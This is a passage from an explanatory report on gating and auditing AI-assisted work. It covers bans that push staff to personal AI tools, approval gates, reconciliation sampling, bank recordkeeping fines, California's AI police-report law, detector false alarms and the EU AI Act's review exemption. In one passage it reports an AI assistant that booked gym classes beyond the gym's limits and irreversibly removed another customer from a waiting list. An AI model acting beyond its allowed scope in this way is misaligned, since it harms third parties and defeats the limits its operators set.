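A gate can also be so strict that people take their work somewhere it doesn't reach. With AI this is easy, because most people have a phone or laptop that their employer doesn't manage. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 78% of people who used AI at work brought their own tools. It also cites the Melbourne survey, in which 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer.

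The most direct evidence of displacement comes from a small number of interviews. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals. Eight worked for companies that prohibited generative AI, and some of the eight admitted using it secretly. Three participants described using it on a personal laptop but not on company devices. One participant, who sometimes supervised colleagues, had "turned a blind eye" to such use.

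These workers had an unusually strong reason to break the rule. One said they needed AI to keep up in meetings, where finding a chat message by keyboard would leave everyone waiting. Other employees might give up more easily, so the interviews show that displacement happens but not how common it is.

Larger studies mostly don't measure how employees respond to a ban. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of how people view privacy when using ChatGPT at work, argues that employees are likely to get round a ban by switching to less vetted tools. The prediction is reasonable, but the study didn't follow anyone through a ban. The Melbourne survey's link between bans and misuse doesn't show that bans cause misuse, because some bans follow it. For example, Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that staff had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, according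 to *Detecting Shadow AI*.

Security Magazine's *28% of Employees Would Use AI at Work Even if Banned* (2025) reports on a survey in which the accounting firm EisnerAmper questioned American desk workers with degrees who had used AI for work in the past year. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and some of those outside the 28% may not have wanted to admit they would break a rule. Taken at face value, though, the result suggests a ban would stop or reduce a lot of AI use.

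A ban could increase the amount of unreviewed AI work. Suppose a company's staff produce 1,000 AI-assisted documents a year and send 80% of them for a special AI review, so 200 go unreviewed. The company then bans AI, but 28% of the use continues in secret. Nobody can submit a secret AI document for AI review, so all 280 go unreviewed. AI use has fallen by almost three-quarters, but the number of unreviewed AI documents has risen by 40%. In this example, the ban reduces that number only if less than 20% of the original use continues.

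The outcome is better if the company reviews every document, whether or not AI wrote it. Staff who secretly used AI can then submit their work for review without admitting it. The reviewer won't know to look for invented sources, but will at least see the text.

Blocking is also incomplete when AI is built into software the company already uses. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a review covering critical infrastructure such as energy and water, notes that people reach AI through personal accounts and features embedded in business software. A company can block a chatbot's website and still have an AI drafting button in its word processor.

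### Advice that a person reads and acts on

Permissions control what an account or program may do, so no permission system can stop someone from reading an AI system's advice and acting on it. Once the advice is on a screen, a person can remember it, retype it or repeat it in a meeting, and then act with their own legitimate authority. The employee who followed the agent's answer on Meta's forum and the engineer who relied on an outdated wiki at Amazon both acted with their own legitimate authority.

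The software can check only whether the person making a change is authorised. To block changes suggested by AI, it would also have to detect the person's reason for making them. So although an agent with read-only access is safer than one that can make changes, it can still cause an outage if someone acts on its confident but wrong answer.

An organisation can put a gate on the change itself. A rule that a second person must approve any change to sensitive permissions would have applied at Meta whether the idea came from an agent, a colleague or an old manual. The second person might have believed the same advice, but would have had a chance to question it.

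A gate at the point where text takes effect covers more routes than a gate at drafting, which has to identify AI use on every route. AI text can enter a court order through a chatbot, a search tool, an intern's notes or a lawyer's brief, and each new product adds to the list. All of these routes lead to the docket, so a gate there can work without identifying where the text came from.

The disadvantage is that such a gate catches mistakes late, when people have already built on them and want to finish. It also covers work that involved no AI, which lengthens the queue. An organisation may want to add an earlier check so that the final reviewer has fewer errors to find. If it can enforce only one, the later gate is usually better.

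Some outputs don't take effect at a point where a gate is easy to place. The report about the Chinese ship influenced officers when they read it, and aircraft were moving before anyone reviewed the evidence behind it. Software could have held the report until a second analyst signed it, but it couldn't have stopped the first analyst from telling a commander about the cargo over the phone. In that case, the last place to enforce a check would have been the decision to send aircraft or board the ship.

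### When a written rule is enough

A written rule can cover things that software can't recognise. A manager can tell staff to get a second opinion on "anything a client might rely on", and most people will know roughly what that includes. A program needs something definite to test, such as a file's type or destination address. A rule also takes little effort to introduce, and a manager can change it by email on the day a new AI tool appears. In an emergency, people can see when following the rule would do more harm than good.

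When mistakes are cheap to fix, a gate may cost more than it saves. Suppose a company produces 1,000 internal memos a year, 200 of them skip review, and 2% of those contain a serious error. That makes four errors, and if each costs $500 to fix, the total is $2,000 a year. If an enforced sign-off added two minutes per memo, staff would spend about 33 hours a year on it, which at $60 an hour also comes to $2,000, before the cost of the software. Reviewers would still miss some of the errors, so the company would do better to leave the written rule as it is.

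The calculation gives a very different result for an order that suspends a state law or a command that deletes customers' records. ASD recommends classifying agents' actions by their impact, likelihood and reversibility, then choosing safeguards to match.

However, it can be hard to tell in advance whether an action can be undone. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked classes at an Australian gym further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. Most people would have considered booking a gym class a safe job for an agent. In a notice about the incident, ASD (2026) recommended having a person review and approve agents' actions.

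Gates built into a system also depend on written rules. Software can require a second engineer's signature, but without a written rule for what that engineer should check before signing, the gate may record only that two people clicked a button.

### A court order that needs a second signature

Suppose a court's filing system rejected any order until someone other than the uploader had opened the file and signed it. The system would store a digital fingerprint of the signed file, so replacing the file with another version would cancel the signature.

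Requiring a second person to approve each ruling would probably have stopped both judges' early drafts from being issued. Uploading the wrong file would not have been enough to issue a ruling, and someone familiar with the case could often have told within minutes whether the file was the final version. But neither judge has explained how the mix-up happened, so the second person might have made the same mistake.

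The four tests show what else the design would need:

- **Routes:** The rule would have to cover orders that the clerk's office enters for a judge, as well as those from the judge's own staff. It couldn't cover a ruling that the judge gives aloud in court.
- **Changes to the gate:** Staff in chambers shouldn't be able to add names to the list of people who may sign.
- **Credentials:** If a judge shares a password with a law clerk, the clerk can upload an order and then sign it as the judge. The system would record two people.
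- **Exceptions:** A judge may need to stop an eviction at midnight when nobody else is awake. The system could accept one signature, record the reason and require a second person to review the order by noon.

Under the emergency exception, the order should stay in force even if a colleague hasn't reviewed it by noon, because the family might otherwise be evicted. The judge's permission to file alone should expire instead, so that the system refuses any further single-signature orders until someone has reviewed the first.

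Even with all this in place, the gate would be much better at catching the wrong version of a document than errors in its content. To catch a false quotation, the second person has to look up the case, and a busy colleague may sign without doing so. The system could check each citation against a database and reject any case that doesn't exist. Checking whether a real case supports the sentence that cites it would be harder to automate.

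The gate would also miss errors that enter before anyone writes the order. A brief containing invented cases partly persuaded Wilner, the retired judge in *Lacey*. If he hadn't looked up the cases, he could have written an order in his own words that reached the wrong result without citing any of them. A second person could have compared that order with the final draft, checked every citation in it and signed it in good faith.

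## How can an organisation find out that work is going round its gate?

Suppose the court with the second-signature rule wants to know how many orders took effect without one. It can't find out from its list of second signatures, because those orders aren't on it. Any gate's records have the same gap, since they list only what arrived. A log with 1,840 approvals looks the same whether the organisation released 1,840 items that year or 4,000.

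The organisation has to start with a list of everything that took effect, then look for the approval that should go with each item. Bookkeepers call this kind of comparison *reconciliation*.

### Matching outputs to approvals

The list of released items has to come from where they take effect, such as a court's docket, the log of changes to a live database or the outgoing mail server. A list taken from the review software would leave out the items that skipped review. Each item on the list should have an approval that covers the same version, comes from someone entitled to give it, and is dated before the release. Digital fingerprints make versions easy to compare. File names are less reliable because an early draft and the final text may share one.

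Suppose a company released 2,000 items last year and finds matching approvals for 1,840. It shouldn't report the other 160 as bypasses. Some may have used an exception path, some may never have needed review, and some may have been approved by email without the reviewer remembering to record it. The company investigates 50 of the 160, chosen at random, and finds that 20 were true bypasses and 30 had innocent explanations.

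estimated bypasses = 160 × (20 / 50) = 64

That is 3.2% of the 2,000 releases. A different sample of 50 items would have given a somewhat different estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46 to 84 bypasses, or 2.3% to 4.2% of releases. If the company investigated 100 items and again found that 40% were bypasses, the interval would narrow to roughly 54 to 74. Investigating all 160 would remove the sampling error, which would be worth the effort if the items were court orders.

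The 1,840 matches need testing too, because someone may have reused an old approval number or edited the text after the reviewer signed it. Suppose the company traces 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds no bypass. By the *rule of three*, when a random sample of *n* contains no cases, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/*n*, which here is 1%. If 1% of the matches were bypasses, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%.

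One per cent of 1,840 is about 18, so the company still can't rule out that many bypasses among the items that looked fine. A clean sample of 30 would have been much less reassuring, because the bypass rate could still have been as high as about 10%.

Both calculations depend on random selection. If a manager picks items from memory, most will have taken the usual route. An overall rate can also hide a concentrated problem, such as one team that skips review every Friday evening, so it makes sense to sample the riskiest work separately.

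### What never appears on the list

Reconciliation and random sampling both miss effects that leave no entry. In the supplier example, the company's list of releases would include the budget, perhaps with a valid approval, but not the unchecked memo that supplied two of the figures. If the analyst had read those figures out in a meeting instead, there would be no memo to find.

An organisation can investigate a few of these cases by working backwards from important decisions. It could pick ten from the past quarter and ask whoever made each one where the main facts came from. This is slow and relies on people's memory and honesty, so it won't show reliably how often work bypasses review. It can still uncover a route that nobody had thought to put on the list.

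### The messages that banks didn't keep

American regulators faced a similar problem with banks, though it didn't involve AI. Financial firms must keep records of many of their business communications, but staff were sending some of those messages by personal text and WhatsApp. A bank that searched its own archive would miss the ones sent this way.

Messages from a third party showed regulators that JPMorgan's traders had been using personal texts and WhatsApp. According to a statement from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, its staff were investigating some of the bank's trading and had subpoenaed certain communications (CFTC, 2021). The subpoenas covered some of the messages that the third party provided. When CFTC staff raised this, the bank told them it knew the practice was widespread and longstanding.

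*JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures and Agrees to Pay $125 Million* (2021), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reports that JPMorgan had often answered the SEC's requests for documents without searching employees' personal devices. Senior supervisors, whose job included enforcing the rule, were also using their own phones for business. JPMorgan paid $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

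Investigators later checked some devices directly. The CFTC's *In the Matter of Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce* (2024) describes a sample of ten employees at a CIBC subsidiary, all of whom had broken the communications policy. The ten weren't a cross-section of the bank, since they included several managing directors and other senior managers, but their messages showed numerous colleagues breaking the policy too. If the ten had been a random sample, the result would imply with 95% confidence that at least 74% of staff were breaking it. Global Relay's *CFTC fines two firms for firm-wide use of unapproved comms* reports that every employee sampled at US Bank and Oppenheimer was also in breach.

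SEC (2026) reports 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022. CFTC (2024) reports that the agency imposed $1.237 billion in penalties on 27 institutions between December 2021 and September 2024.

CIBC told the CFTC that it had tightened its policies, training and surveillance. It had also given all staff approved apps for remote use, and company phones to all front-office staff, who deal with clients and markets. The apps and phones may matter most because they make the rule easier to follow, an approach Koppel and colleagues recommended for hospital scanners. JPMorgan had to hire a compliance consultant to review how it preserved messages from personal devices and how it dealt with employees who broke the rules.

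The SEC has since criticised these cases, saying in a 2026 statement that they identified no direct harm to investors and misallocated the agency's resources. Commissioner Mark Uyeda told a conference that the agency would no longer prioritise stand-alone cases of this kind (Nicodemus, 2026). The CFTC continued to bring some, but its September 2025 penalties were markedly lower than the earlier ones, according to Banking Dive.

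Critics reasonably complain about the size of fines for missing records. Their point about harm is weaker, because missing messages also make harm difficult to find. In 2021 the SEC said that JPMorgan's failures had delayed its access to evidence and in some cases permanently destroyed it. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that the fines pushed firms to keep better records. That is likely, but the total fines measure enforcement and can't show how much business bankers still conduct on their own phones.

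### Access logs and saved drafts

An organisation can look for signs of this in its own logs. An access log may show that a reviewer approved a 40-page report without opening it, which suggests that they didn't read it, unless they read a printed copy. A company chatbot's log may show that someone produced a client memo but never submitted it for review. They may have thrown the memo away, so the log is a reason to ask what happened to it rather than proof that they bypassed review. Company logs also miss work done through personal AI accounts, which surveys suggest are common.

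Comparing a saved draft with the final text shows what people changed, which a log cannot show. California now requires police to keep such a draft. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 524 (SB 524) in October 2025, making California the first state to require officers to disclose that AI helped write a report, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. Police agencies had to adopt a policy by 1 January 2026, according to LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI Assisted Police Reports*.

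Section 13663 of the California Penal Code, added by SB 524, requires a police report written wholly or partly with AI to name each AI program used and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer who prepared the report must sign it to verify its contents and confirm that the facts are true and correct.

The law requires the agency to keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, according to the text on Counsel Stack. A draft doesn't count as the officer's statement. The agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI. The Los Angeles sheriff's manual, *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, explains that the trail must identify any audio or video the AI worked from, too.

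These terms are narrower than those originally proposed. The bill the California Legislature (2025) first considered would have required a record of every change to an AI-written report and who made it. The final law defines the first draft as the initial text produced solely by AI. Someone can therefore compare that text with the signed report, but may not be able to tell who made a particular change or when.

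The comparison is still useful. If an officer has signed 200 reports identical to their AI drafts, a supervisor has good reason to ask how carefully the officer read them. Matching text doesn't prove careless reading, since an accurate draft needs no changes. Heavy editing doesn't prove a good review either, because an officer can rewrite the style and leave a false statement in place.

Some of the pressure to keep drafts came from criticism of Draft One, a product from the police-equipment company Axon that writes reports from body-camera audio. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated it in 2025 and drew attention to an Axon product manager's remarks. "We don't store the original draft and that's by design," the manager had said, adding that Axon didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors.

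EFF objects that an officer caught in a false statement could blame the AI, and that this would be hard to disprove without the AI's draft. EFF also obtained examples of the audit log that Axon promoted as a safeguard, and found that they showed little about how officers used the tool.

Axon has some reason to worry about disclosure, because lawyers could treat an unchecked draft as the officer's own account. SB 524 addresses this by specifying that the draft is not the officer's account. Discarding the draft also avoids the problem, but it destroys the evidence of what the officer corrected.

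Any reconciliation must also start from a list of the reports that contain AI-written text, and that list may be incomplete. EFF found that Axon's product didn't let agencies pick out these reports, though an agency could make them searchable by adding a keyword. The sentence that SB 524 prescribes could serve as that keyword. But searching for it won't find a report by an officer who used a personal chatbot and left the sentence out, and the agency probably won't have the first draft of that report either.

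### Disclosure statements and AI detectors

An organisation that relies on disclosure statements learns only about the AI use people are willing to admit. Most of the agent-assisted changes to infrastructure code described earlier carried no disclosure, so a count of disclosures can greatly understate AI use. A statement that "a person has reviewed this text" is also weak evidence by itself, because anyone can type it.

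Some organisations use AI-text detectors to look for undisclosed AI use. These programs estimate whether AI wrote a text, but they don't show whether anyone checked it.

Detectors also make very different errors on different kinds of writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on abstracts of academic papers. The abstracts from 2013 to 2015 were almost certainly written by people, because today's chatbots didn't exist then.

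| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts from 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| The same abstracts after light AI editing | 64% | 38% |
| Abstracts from 2023–25 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| The same abstracts after light AI editing | 80% | 49% |

Some of the flags on recent originals may be correct, since some of those researchers may have used AI. Flags on lightly edited text are correct if the organisation's rule covers any use of AI, but they are false accusations if it covers only text that AI wrote. The detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI-written abstracts that had been run through a "humanizer", a tool that disguises AI text.

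Other recent tests are partly more favourable to detectors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that the same two products rarely gave an "AI" label to essays submitted before ChatGPT's release. False alarms became much more common when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels. They couldn't measure how many AI-assisted essays the detectors missed, because they didn't know which applicants had used AI. An employer checking its staff's memos would have the same difficulty.

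False alarms can also depend on layout. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that detectors set to flag 1% of human writing in standard test collections had higher false-alarm rates on real web pages. The errors clustered on particular sites, apparently because the detectors were reacting to page templates. A company whose reports all share a template might have the same trouble. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) concludes that false alarms remain a major problem and that a detector tuned to common tests may fail when a university or conference uses it to enforce a policy.

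Even an AI detector with a low error rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose staff declare 1,000 memos free of AI, but chatbots wrote 20 of them. A detector that catches all 20 but also flags 1% of the human-written memos will wrongly flag about ten, so a third of its flags will be false. At a 5% error rate, it will wrongly flag 49, more than twice as many as it catches.

Detectors may wrongly flag some staff more often than others. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of English essays by non-native speakers. Schnell cautions that this doesn't necessarily apply to current detectors, but an employer with international staff would want to test that before using one. A detector can reasonably help decide which unmatched items to investigate first, but it shouldn't be used to settle whether anyone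 bypassed review.

### Reports from the people involved

The person who skipped a check often discovers the mistake before anyone else. If an analyst notices that unchecked figures from a memo are in the budget and says so, the company can correct them that afternoon. But an analyst who expects a warning or a dismissal has a strong reason to stay quiet. A company can promise not to punish anyone who promptly reports an accidental bypass or a near miss, and reserve discipline for people who conceal one.

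Regulators offer similar incentives to firms. In September 2024, the SEC charged 12 firms over unrecorded messages. One of them, Qatalyst Partners, paid no penalty because it had reported itself and worked to fix the problem, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits nearly a dozen firms with $88M in penalties* (2024). The other 11 agreed to pay a total of $88.2 million.

The number of reports is a bad measure of how often bypasses happen. It may rise because staff have begun to trust the promise, or fall because someone got into trouble for reporting. It is more useful when compared with the estimate from a reconciliation. If the company in the example estimates 64 bypasses and staff reported five, most are going unreported, and managers should find out why before they treat the low number of reports as good news.

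### When the law makes review count

Human review now has legal consequences for some text published in the European Union. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use AI professionally to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to label it if it has been under either human review or editorial control, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

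The obligation has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, did not change that date (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*). A grace period until 2 December 2026 covered only a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in the output of AI systems already on the market (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

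The guidelines aren't legally binding, but they set a demanding standard for review. The European Commission defines it as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and judgement, including at least a check of the facts. Correcting grammar, cursory approval and review by another AI system are not enough, so what this report calls a hollow review doesn't qualify for the exemption. Whoever holds editorial responsibility must also be publicly identifiable, with easy-to-find contact details.

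The exemption also ends if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. If an editor checks an article at noon and an automated tool rewrites its summary at one o'clock, the published version needs a label unless somebody reviews it again.

The rule doesn't cover much of the work discussed so far. It doesn't apply to internal documents, private correspondence or a consultant's advice to a client, so the supplier memo would need neither a label nor a review. A public weather warning or a listed company's report to investors could need a label or a review.

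A reader can't tell from an unlabelled article whether someone checked it, so if a regulator asks later, the publisher will need evidence from its own records. The Commission says that having an editorial policy isn't enough to meet the standard, so a useful record names the reviewer, the exact version and the facts the reviewer checked. Publishers who sign a voluntary code of practice commit to having suitable review policies and a named holder of editorial responsibility, according to IRIS's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

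Article 50(4) lets a publisher skip human review of AI text if it labels the text. A publisher that thinks a label will put readers off has a reason to review its articles properly, and also a reason to claim that it did. Reconciliation can help to show whether it did. The publisher, or an outside auditor, would take the unlabelled articles that involved AI and look for an earlier approval of each published version. Where the fingerprints of the approved and published versions differ, somebody would still have to read both to see whether the change was a corrected comma or a new paragraph.
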